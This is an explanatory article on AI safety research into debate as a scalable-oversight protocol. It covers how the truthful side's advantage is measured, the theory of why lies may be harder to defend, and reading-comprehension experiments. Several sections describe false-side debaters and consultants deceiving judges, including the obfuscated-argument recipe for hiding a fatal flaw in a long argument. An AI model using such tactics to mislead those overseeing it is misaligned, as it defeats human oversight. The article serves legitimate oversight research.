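# Debater strength and the success of truthful positions in language-model debate

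## How do the experiments work, and how is the truthful side's advantage measured?

In AI safety research, debate is a protocol in which two language models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one. The judge may be a person or another model, and usually has less information or weaker reasoning ability than the debaters. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not answer alone. In the experiments, one debater argues for the correct answer (the truthful side) and the other for an incorrect one (the false side), regardless of which answer either model would choose on its own. Debate is only useful if the truthful side tends to win. It would be much more useful if the truthful side won more often as the debaters became more skilled, because better models would then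 improve supervision.

The experiments are motivated by a problem called scalable oversight. Developers train language models partly on ratings. People or other models judge which outputs are better, and training pushes the model towards outputs like those. With human raters, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works while the raters can tell good outputs from bad. When they can't, training produces models that sound truthful but may not be, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) describe the developer's choice between expert labels, which are expensive and slow to collect, and labels from models, which are cheaper but vary in quality and can be exploited.

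To be able to score their experiments, researchers use questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), calls this design "sandwiching". A non-expert works with an AI system through some protocol, and the researchers check whether the non-expert becomes as accurate as an expert.

### One debate, from question to verdict

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built the set-up that much later work has copied, and one of the debates they published shows how it runs. The question is about a science-fiction story. It asks who Teena is and what part she plays in the first two chapters. Both answers on offer make her Eddie's friend and neighbour, and both send her on a hike with him. According to the correct one they go prospecting, find no trace of radioactivity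 and have lunch. According to the wrong one he uses the hike to teach her about isotopes. (He does explain isotopes to her in the story, but later, over dinner.)

Each debater receives the whole story, the question, both answers and an instruction to defend one of them. The two prompts are otherwise the same, and neither reveals which answer is correct. Before each argument, the debater writes in a private scratchpad that its opponent and the judge don't see. In successive rounds, it is told to use the scratchpad to plan a case and pick quotations, then to list the flaws in the opponent's argument, and then to answer the opponent's criticisms. It then writes its argument for the round in at most 150 words. Both debaters write at the same time from the transcript of the earlier rounds, so neither can reply to the other within a round.

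In round one, the truthful side quotes Eddie insisting that there must be uranium nearby, a line saying that the pair had searched for most of the morning, and Eddie's suggestion that they eat their sandwiches. The false side quotes Eddie's long explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive. In round two, the truthful side replies that this explanation comes at dinner, after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The false side says its opponent has missed the point of the hike and offers more of Eddie's physics. In round three, the truthful side repeats its point about timing, and the false side falls back on arguing that Teena's education runs through the whole story, so it hardly matters when the lesson took place.

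The judge, who has not read the story, sees the question, the two answers and the transcript. A tool has marked the quotations in the transcript that match the story. Human judges can give any confidence from 5% to 95% except 50%, and the answer they consider more likely counts as their choice. The person judging this debate put 85% on the correct answer, because the talk about isotopes seemed to have happened at dinner. Model judges only choose A or B. They read each transcript twice, with the answers in swapped positions, because they tend to choose one position more often whatever the arguments.

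Other groups vary the format. Many of the debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment came from New York University's debate team. After the opening statements, debaters took turns, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared simultaneous turns with sequential ones, where the second speaker has seen the first one's argument, and found no significant difference in how often the judge was right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, keep three simultaneous rounds, with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides. They avoid sequential turns because of earlier evidence that judges lean towards whoever speaks second.

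### Consultancy, and why it is easy to beat

Khan and colleagues remark that a lone advocate could easily have found convincing quotations for either answer about Teena. In consultancy, the judge hears only one such advocate. A single model, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it. The consultant argues for the correct answer half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced the protocol as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person who cannot check the facts deals with one expert who may be misleading them. In Khan and colleagues' version, the consultant gets twice as many words per round as a debater, so the judge reads about as much argument as in a debate.

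The even split between correct and incorrect assignments has a large effect on the scores. Write $p_C$ for how often the judge believes a consultant who has the correct answer, and $p_I$ for how often the judge believes one who has the incorrect answer. Then

$$\text{judge accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_C + 1 - p_I).$$

A judge who believes everybody scores exactly 50%. A judge who believes 90% of consultants cannot score above 60%, and gets there only by believing every correct consultant and 80% of the incorrect ones. In his talk Michael says that the model judge in the experiments of Khan and colleagues did believe the consultant about 90% of the time. Its accuracy in consultancy was 54%. (The same arithmetic bears on the finding that more persuasive consultants make judges less accurate. Once consultants win most of the time, any further gain in persuasiveness lowers the ceiling on accuracy.)

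The same trusting judge would do much better if the consultant chose its own side. Kenton and colleagues looked at the cases in which the consultant was assigned the answer the model would have given anyway. On questions about a text the judge could not see, that answer was correct 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would have scored 88%. Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) had proposed letting the model choose what to argue for. Elasky and colleagues use this variant as their main baseline because, they argue, making a model defend an answer it would not endorse artificially weakens consultancy.

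In open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about as convinced when the consultant chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one, so a judge can score high while catching almost none of the consultant's mistakes. Ordinary consultancy assigns the consultant the right answer half the time, which gives it the same starting odds as debate and makes their accuracies comparable. Still, Kenton and colleagues say of their own results that a win for debate over ordinary consultancy is weak evidence. They would find it more impressive if debate clearly beat a judge who answered the question with no help.

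### Hidden-text tasks, open tasks and QuALITY

An experiment also needs a gap in information or ability between the debaters and the judge. In a hidden-text task, the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot, as with Teena and Eddie. In an open task, the judge sees everything the debaters see, so any gap is in ability, usually because the debaters are stronger models than the judge. Kenton and colleagues' open tasks include school mathematics, formal logic and very hard science questions. Elasky and colleagues use competitive programming and abstract grid puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

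Hiding the text prevents the judge from working out the answer without the debate. It also lets experimenters use the best available model as the judge, which is useful because Khan and colleagues found that the weaker models of the time judged badly. Kenton and colleagues object that the handicap is artificial, because future systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and knowledge, not just in what they have read. A judge who lacks a document may mainly need someone to find the right passage in it, which is different from needing help to follow a hard proof that the judge can already see.

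The usual hidden-text task comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long English texts, which average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The question writers read each text in full and wrote four options per question. Pang and colleagues then tested the questions on two groups of readers. One group had unlimited time, while the other had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, then five seconds to answer. The questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong make up the HARD half of the set. The majority vote among new readers with unlimited time was correct on 89% of them.

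Khan and colleagues filtered the data further, keeping only science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg so that general knowledge would not help the judge. They also kept only questions that every reader without time pressure had answered correctly but fewer than half of the readers under time pressure had. They then cut the four options to two, the correct one and the wrong one that readers had identified as most tempting. The filtering seems to have worked, since a model judge given neither the story nor a debate scored 48%, about what guessing would produce.

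An implausible wrong answer would give the truthful side an advantage that had nothing to do with debate. On most of their tasks, Kenton and colleagues drew the wrong answer at random from the options, so the size of the truthful side's advantage on those tasks is not strictly comparable with that on the QuALITY questions.

### Win rates, ratings and accuracy

Take $N$ questions, each with two candidate answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Debater $D_1$ argues for $a_1$, debater $D_2$ for $a_2$, and $J$ judges. Khan and colleagues define the win rate of $D_1$ as the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer:

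$$\omega_1(D_1,D_2,J)=\frac{\text{number of questions on which } J \text{ picks } a_1}{N}$$

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they run every match again with the assignments swapped and take the average:

$$\bar\omega_1=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\omega_1(D_1,D_2,J)+1-\omega_1(D_2,D_1,J)\big]$$

(In the second run $D_2$ holds $a_1$, so $D_1$ wins whenever the judge does not pick $a_1$.) This average is the persuasiveness of $D_1$ against that opponent. It is appealing largely because it needs no answer key, so a developer could keep measuring it and training for it on questions whose answers nobody knows.

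To compare many debaters at once, Khan and colleagues convert these averages into Elo ratings, the skill scores that chess players use. The ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$ should satisfy

$$\bar\omega_1=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

so that equal ratings mean even chances and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. No set of ratings reproduces every result exactly, and the researchers take the set with the smallest squared error. Only the gaps carry information. The zero point is arbitrary, and they put it at the plain version of Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model of 2023.

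Truth has not entered yet. It comes in when they treat each debater as two players, one who always argues for correct answers, with rating $E^C$, and one who always argues for incorrect answers, with rating $E^I$. If $D_1$ holds all the correct answers, its win rate is

$$\omega_C=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_1^C-E_2^I)/400}}$$

The correct-answer advantage of a debater is the difference between its own two ratings, $A=E^C-E^I$. Computing it does require an answer key.

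Judge accuracy, finally, is how often the judge picks the correct answer when a debater meets a copy of itself, which researchers call self-play. One copy is then the truthful side and the other the false side, so judge accuracy and the truthful side's win rate are the same number. Khan and colleagues measured it directly, by running such debates on fresh questions. But the ratings also imply a value for it. With both copies in the formula above, everything cancels except the advantage:

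$$\text{judge accuracy}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-A/400}}$$

In self-play, judges would be right 50% of the time if the truthful side had no advantage, about 64% if its advantage were 100 points, and about 76% if it were 200. The debater's overall level does not enter the calculation, so weak and strong debaters with the same advantage would produce the same judge accuracy.

(A warning for anyone comparing papers: Kenton and colleagues divide by 500 in these formulas where Khan and colleagues divide by 400. On their scale a lead of 100 points means a win rate of about 61%, and 100 of their points are worth 80 of the others.)

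### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Evidence for one of three different claims is often quoted as evidence for the others. The first is that the truthful side wins more than half the time, which only requires the advantage to be above zero. The second is that judges are more accurate when the debaters are stronger. The third is that the correct-answer advantage grows with skill, so that a better debater improves more at defending correct answers than incorrect ones.

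Models of different strength can have the same advantage. Suppose a strong model has a rating of 250 when its answer is correct and 150 when it is incorrect, while a weak model has ratings of 50 and −50. Each model's advantage is the difference between its two ratings, which is 100 points in both cases.

| Truthful side | False side | Rating gap | Truthful side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (250) | Strong (150) | 100 | 64% |
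| Weak (50) | Weak (−50) | 100 | 64% |
| Strong (250) | Weak (−50) | 300 | 85% |
| Weak (50) | Strong (150) | −100 | 36% |

In the bottom row, the strong model wins about 64% of the time while arguing for the incorrect answer. Both models do better when defending the correct answer, and by the same margin, but the difference in skill outweighs this advantage. A positive advantage therefore means that a debater does better with the correct answer than it would with the incorrect one. The truthful side can still lose a particular debate, or even most debates of a particular kind.

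Averaged over the two mismatched rows, the judge is right about 60% of the time. Replacing the weak model with a second copy of the strong one raises accuracy to 64%. Somebody could fairly report that stronger debaters had made the judge more accurate, but accuracy rose because the two sides were now evenly matched, and the correct-answer advantage did not change. Self-play is a cleaner test because, as long as the Elo formula fits, accuracy rises only when the advantage grows. For self-play accuracy to rise in this example, the strong model's two ratings would have to move apart. If they moved to 300 and 100, its advantage would be 200 and judges would be right 76% of the time, though its average rating would be the same.

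Real results are messier because the Elo formula is only an approximation and cross-play, meaning debates between different models, gives indirect evidence about any one model's advantage. In the example, the two mismatched gaps, 300 and −100, add up to 200, the sum of the two models' advantages. A single pairing gives only this sum, so working out each model's share requires results against several opponents. The two main experiments of 2024 differ on whether the advantage grows with skill. Khan and colleagues report that it does, whereas Kenton and colleagues found a positive advantage for every debater but no clear trend on open tasks.

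### Making a debater stronger without training it

Studying the effect of debater skill requires debaters of many skill levels. Khan and colleagues compared models ranging from weak to strong, but a stronger model differs from a weaker one in many ways at once. It reads the story better, quotes it more accurately and writes better prose. They therefore also varied each model's skill by using more computation to produce its arguments.

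Their main method is best-of-N, in which the debater writes N candidate arguments each round, up to 32 in these experiments. A scoring model that has not seen the story reads each candidate next to a stock reply from the opponent (the real reply does not exist yet, because both sides write at once) and gives the probability that it would choose the debater's answer. The candidate with the highest probability goes into the transcript. The scoring model was GPT-4-Turbo, which was also the main judge, so the arguments were in effect selected to persuade the judge itself. Kenton and colleagues used a simpler version, in which the debating model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the most persuasive of four candidates it had written.

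In critique-and-refinement, a critic model that can read the story writes several short critiques of a draft argument. A scoring model picks the most helpful critique, and the debater uses it to rewrite the draft. Khan and colleagues found that this raised persuasiveness less than best-of-N did for the same number of model calls. It also made debaters on the false side more likely to concede, since an honest critique of a bad case can be hard to act on.

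Neither method uses the answer key, and both work the same way for either side. Selecting for persuasiveness could have helped the false side more, by picking out its most convincing distortions, and Khan and colleagues found that this happened in consultancy.

Both methods are imperfect substitutes for the 2018 proposal, which was to train models by rewarding them for winning debates. Best-of-N can only choose among arguments the model was already fairly likely to write. If a misleading argument turns up once in a thousand attempts, a batch of sixteen has less than a 2% chance of containing it, whereas training that rewards the argument each time it wins can make the model use it regularly. The same is true of an unusually good honest argument. Kenton and colleagues add that the theory of debate predicts accurate verdicts only once training is complete and the debaters have settled into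 their best strategies. None of the debaters in these two sets of experiments was close to that point.

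## Why might skill help the truthful side more than the false side?

The reason to expect the correct answer's advantage to grow as debaters get stronger comes from the original proposal. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper argues that a lie has to fit the surrounding facts, that an opponent can attack it where it fits worst, and that the dispute then narrows until the judge can settle it. It treats the claim as something to test in each setting, and supports it with examples and mathematics, apart from a small experiment on images of handwritten digits.

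### A lie has to hold up at its weakest point

Irving and colleagues informally played a game in which two debaters can see a photograph, the judge can't, and each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge. Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the false side has to call it a dog. The truthful side draws a small rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. The false side can't admit to an eye there, so it says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. The truthful side replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Every answer from the false side adds a claim it must then defend, while the truthful side can read its next answer off the picture. The argument can end at a single disputed pixel, which a debater can reveal. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult once the players knew the game.

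Under the 2018 rules, a debater can ignore nine of its opponent's points and win by refuting the tenth, whereas speakers in competitive debating lose credit for any argument they leave unanswered. A false case therefore has to hold up at every point. Irving and colleagues worry that human judges may find this rule unnatural, and may go on believing a moving argument after the opponent has shown that a lesser point was misleading.

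Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a dispute narrows. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose the false side claims 78,499. It must give figures for the lower and upper halves of the range that add up to its total. The true figures are 41,538 and 36,960, so at least one of its figures is wrong. The truthful side points to a wrong half, the false side has to split that half too, and after about twenty splits they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition at each split and whether that last number is prime.

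Irving and colleagues prove this for a debate in which the human judge is replaced by a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer fairly easy questions alone and harder ones if a debater gives it a proof to check. Each further exchange of arguments extends the range of questions it can answer. If the number of exchanges can also grow polynomially, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Under those conditions, the truthful side would win every debate, and its correct-answer advantage would have no upper limit.

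### Why the advantage need not rise steadily

The theorem describes perfect play and does not imply that the truthful side's advantage grows with every improvement towards it. A model might learn to distort quotations before it learns to expose distortions, and the truthful side's advantage would then shrink for a while. Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system will play perfectly, and call the hope that nearly perfect play is also honest "far from a solid argument". They also describe a cycle that training might fall into, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so the first to lie again wins.

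Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show that debaters can fail to find a winning honest strategy even when one exists. Earlier theory assumed that debaters know how the judge will rule, but in this paper they must learn this from its verdicts. In one example, a proposer faces the same yes-or-no question in every round and chooses between two arguments. With the stronger argument, the judge returns the correct answer whatever the opponent replies. With the weaker one, the judge returns whichever answer the opponent names. A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weaker argument. If the opponent repeats that answer, the judge accepts it, so the proposer has no reason to change and the judge's answer is wrong in every later round.

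That opponent is strange because it concedes every time. It counts as optimal only because Lechner and colleagues score opponents by their worst case, which is equally bad for all of them. Expected mistakes are a more sensible objective, and an opponent that always contradicts the proposer keeps them to 1.5. But in another of their examples, debaters with this objective can still be wrong in half the rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

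### Hiding a flaw in a long argument

In the prime-counting debate, the truthful side needs to know which half of the count is wrong. If it knows only that the total is wrong, it has to guess which half.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a serious weakness in debate. They had people debate physics problems and changed the rules whenever the dishonest debater found a new trick. For instance, they introduced cross-examination to counter ambiguity. But they found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither debater could locate, although both knew the conclusion was false.

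They give a recipe in formal logic for defending a false claim F. The false side picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and argues that A holds and that A implies F. Exactly one of these steps is wrong. If A is true, the wrong step is the implication, and if A is false, it is A itself, because logic counts any implication from a false statement as true. An opponent who can't tell whether A is true doesn't know which step to attack. The false side then splits each step in the same way, which makes four steps, then eight, and still only one of them is wrong.

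After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 steps. If the opponent picks one at random for the judge to check, the judge misses the error 99.9% of the time. Checking 20 steps raises the chance of finding it to only about 2%. The judge also learns little if all 20 are correct. Suppose the judge started at even odds between this argument and an honest one with 1,024 correct steps. The honest argument always passes 20 checks and the false one passes 98% of the time, so the judge should give the honest one a probability of 50.5%.

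For a long argument to protect the false side, the truthful side must also be unable to convince the judge that its opponent would have found any flaw in the truthful argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that it has factors, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. The false side can claim that the number is prime, divide the range of possible factors into intervals and declare each one empty. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this would work in practice, because the truthful side could explain why factors are hard to find and why mistakes in its own proof would be easier to spot. In the physics debates, they found no such difference between the two sides' arguments. The truthful arguments were long too, with around 30 steps before the debaters were even halfway through. An expert may also distrust a step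 because of experience with similar problems, which is hard to present to a layperson as an argument.

Greater skill could favour the false side when a flaw is hidden in a long argument, because building such an argument can take much less work than searching it. As an invented example, suppose weak debaters can split a claim three times, into 8 steps, and have time to examine 4. The truthful side then finds the flaw half the time. If strong debaters can examine 64 steps but can also split a claim ten times, into 1,024 steps, the truthful side finds the flaw only about 6% of the time. The correct-answer advantage falls from zero to about −470 Elo points. Greater skill would instead favour the truthful side if strong debaters learned where flaws tend to be and no longer had to search at random. The effect of skill therefore depends on whether the ability to find errors grows faster than the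 ability to hide them.

### Protocols that limit obfuscation

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a long argument deserves trust only if either the debaters can search it thoroughly enough to find a single flaw or the argument is so robust that only many flaws together could make it fail. Later theoretical work has developed both ideas.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, study debates in which one debater writes out an argument, the other searches the whole argument for a faulty step, and a person checks only the step named. They prove that the honest debater can win with not much more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. They assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and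 that a person with enough time could have verified the answer by reading everything. Where human judgements vary, they also assume that small shifts in many of them can't add up to a large change in the result.

A model can easily read 1,024 steps, so this protocol would handle the example above. But after forty splits, the argument would have about a trillion steps, and no debater could write it out. This can happen even on questions that a model answers quickly because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version of a calculation that people can check may be far longer than the model's own.

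*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that the opponent find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and must say whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges the last subclaim, and the prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's errors.

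Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can identify the false one. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it uses the same strategy in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01. A prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find.

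The cost is that some correct arguments lose too, because an estimator can also doubt every step of a sound but delicate argument. The proof that an honest prover comes out ahead therefore assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. (The first version of the paper defined stability differently and had an error in its main theorem, which the authors have since corrected.)

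Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator can keep a dishonest prover's score low without much more computation, even if the argument is unstable. This guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the estimator has to suit that particular prover. The computation required also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per split, by a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

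*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that works for each individual question. Suppose one debater, Alice, argues that most of the 99 papers on a topic support some claim, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. The other debater, Bob, can know nothing about the papers, pick one of the 66 at random, and still have about a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. If Alice had listed only 50, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check them all to find it. The rules let Bob win immediately if he shows that an argument is this fragile.

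Li and colleagues measure fragility with a number ρ, equivalent to the one in the stability condition, which is 4 when two thirds of the papers support the claim. If Alice's answer is wrong and the debate goes down *d* levels, Bob exposes her with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}$$

however she plays. With ρ = 4 and three levels this is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of catching her. With 99 subclaims at every split, checking everything would mean almost a million judgements. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Alice must still be able to answer all her subclaims and find a way of splitting the question that isn't fragile, and the proof assumes that the human verdict at the end is correct.

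They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only collect human judgements and can't exploit how people reach them. This leaves the logic example unsolved. Each split in this example has two steps that must both hold, so ρ is 2. After ten rounds, the guarantee is 1 in 1,024, the same as guessing. The protocol can exclude such arguments by capping ρ below 2, but then honest arguments with the same structure lose too.

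None of these guarantees covers the debates run by Khan and colleagues or Kenton and colleagues, where debaters write whatever they like and the judge picks an answer.

### What happened when models trained on prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as provers and estimators on QuALITY questions. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for exposing the estimator's errors. Larger commercial models took the place of the human judge at the end.

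Almost every assumption of the theory failed. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it could see the passage. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support. The prover's rewards stayed near or below zero, and in the smallest model its behaviour hardly changed. The final verdicts were also noisy, which made it harder for both models to learn.

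Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, rather than to small scale. Their experiment can't really separate the two explanations, because training that barely changes the prover doesn't test the incentives. They also kept the debates shallow and never measured obfuscation. As they point out, the result doesn't refute the protocol, but it does show that weak models can fall well short of the theory's assumptions even on ordinary reading questions.

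### Widening, constant or shrinking

If experiments find that the correct-answer advantage widens with skill, debaters' ability to expose errors is improving faster than their ability to hide them, at least on those questions and over that range of models. Irving and colleagues' argument depends on this result. It wouldn't rule out obfuscation later, because a question about a short story leaves little room for a thousand-step argument when both debaters can look up the passage that settles it.

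If the truthful side had an advantage that stayed the same as debaters became stronger, lies could still be harder to defend than to refute, and debate would be worth using for that reason. But judges would gain nothing from stronger debaters, and the hope of using debate to supervise much more capable models would depend on debaters eventually coming closer to perfect play.

If stronger debaters are better at hiding flaws in their arguments (obfuscation), the truthful side's advantage should shrink as debaters improve. Judges could still be right most of the time while it shrank, so a developer would have to compare debaters of different strengths to notice the decline. If the advantage fell below zero, judges would be less accurate than a coin toss. Win rates alone wouldn't reveal the cause, because the advantage could also shrink if judges were swayed by good prose.

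## Did the advantage widen with skill on reading comprehension?

Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters gained more from holding the correct answer than weaker ones did on QuALITY's science-fiction stories, at least when a language model was the judge. Judges were right more often as a result. Earlier experiments on the same kind of question gave little reason to expect this. Arguments did not help judges in the first two, and debates between language models worked no better than consultancy in the third.

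### Experiments before 2024

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 experienced writers to defend answers to QuALITY questions. A writer argued for one answer, correct or incorrect, in at most 500 characters and picked up to three short quotations to support it. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds per question and could search the story as they worked. On some questions they had only the story, on others they also saw the quotations for both answers, and on the rest they saw the quotations and the arguments. The quotations made judges more accurate, but judges did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments.

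In the earlier study, neither writer had replied to the other, and Parrish and colleagues suspected that this mattered. For the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. They chose the better half of a pool of judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement, with the option to abstain. The judges were right 75% of the time with only the story and quotations, 73% with the arguments, and 72% after reading the rebuttals. The differences were not significant, and a stronger incentive to abstain when unsure did not change the conclusion.

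Judges in both experiments could search the story, so the arguments had to improve on what a reader can find in a few minutes. Michael and colleagues gave judges no access to the story. All their judges were human, but the debaters and consultants were either humans or GPT-4. When humans argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 argued, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so adding an opponent made no measurable difference.

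GPT-4 was a weak consultant and debater. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, which left an opponent little to correct. As a debater, GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. Judges also rated it low on engaging with the other side's arguments.

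Michael and colleagues saw a trend in these four numbers. With a stronger debater (a trained person) instead of a weaker one (GPT-4), accuracy was higher in debate (84% versus 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). This was the first evidence that debater skill might help the truthful side, but it was weak because neither difference was statistically significant and people differ from GPT-4 in much more than skill. The researchers had also added consultancy and the GPT-4 debaters months after the human debates began, by which time the group of participants had changed.

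They also read the debates that judges got wrong. In 46% of them, the truthful side had failed to use important evidence from the story, a mistake that a better debater would make less often. As they acknowledge, though, a better debater would also be better at defending the wrong answer, and reading the mistakes can't show which improvement would be larger. Finding out takes debaters of many skill levels, each arguing both sides.

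### Twenty debaters and forty pairings

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models: seven versions of GPT-4-Turbo, seven of Claude 2.1, five of GPT-3.5-Turbo, and plain Claude 1.3. Versions of the same model differed in how much best-of-N selection or critique-and-refinement they used.

The researchers used a Swiss-style tournament, in which players meet opponents with similar records, instead of a full round robin, which would have needed 190 pairings. They ranked the debaters from preliminary results, paired each with the nearest one in the ranking that it had not yet met, and re-sorted the list after every round. To save money, they stopped after four rounds, or 40 pairings. Each pairing covered 291 questions under both assignments, for about 23,000 debates in all. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates.

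Models earned higher ratings when they argued for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. The choice of base model was the best predictor of a debater's rating. All five GPT-3.5-Turbo versions ranked lowest. GPT-4-Turbo took the first three places, but Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 came fourth, ahead of plain GPT-4-Turbo in eleventh.

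The truthful side still lost many debates between unevenly matched debaters. Khan and colleagues report one win rate per pairing, averaged over both assignments of the correct and incorrect answers. This average sets a minimum for how often the stronger debater won with the incorrect answer. Claude 2.1 won 86.5% of its debates against plain GPT-3.5-Turbo. Even if it won every debate in which it held the correct answer, it must have won at least 73% of the others.

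| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Stronger debater's win rate | Minimum win rate on the false side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain | 86.5% | 73% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 and 8 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-2 | 82.9% | 66% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-8 | 81.9% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain | 77.4% | 55% |

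In all four pairings, the judge was wrong more often than right when the stronger debater argued for the incorrect answers. In the last pairing, both debaters were the same model, but one had 16 attempts at each argument. So the tournament doesn't support the idea that an honest weak model can do as well as a much stronger dishonest one. Its main result is about what happens when both sides improve together.

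The gains from best-of-N shrank as N grew. Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving beyond best-of-16, and suggest that the higher randomness setting they used for best-of-32 may have made its arguments too varied. But the gains seem to have nearly stopped by best-of-8. Best-of-16 beat best-of-4 in 53.4% of debates, a lead of about 24 Elo points, but won only 50.4% against best-of-8 and 50.5% against best-of-32. With 582 debates in each pairing, chance alone can easily move a win rate by two percentage points, so best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 were effectively equal.

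### Self-play on new questions

The same tournament win rates determine both a debater's overall rating and its advantage, so an error in one can carry over into the other. Khan and colleagues therefore ran self-play debates for every debater on 400 questions not used in the tournament. Judge accuracy rose with tournament rating, which is better evidence that the advantage widens than the tournament results alone.

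When both debaters were GPT-4-Turbo using best-of-16, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time. It scored 48% with only the question and answers and 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between those two scores. By the Elo formula, 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the debater arguing for the correct answer. Reaching 92.5% would have required an advantage of about 440 points, so the strongest debaters still had plenty of room to improve.

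People judged the debates better than the model did. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another (choosing them by accuracy would have required an answer key). On 47 questions, with the same best-of-16 debaters, these judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% in consultancy. Without debate, people scored 60% on a different set of questions. The 88% accuracy corresponds to an advantage of about 350 points, much more than the same debaters had in front of the model judge, so the advantage depends partly on the judge.

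The human judges' stated confidence also helped identify correct verdicts. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, about two thirds of the questions remained, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were correct.

### Consultancy went the other way

Khan and colleagues also used best-of-N and critiques to make consultants more persuasive. Consultants won more often, but most of the gain came when they argued for incorrect answers. The model judge's accuracy fell, reaching 54% with best-of-16.

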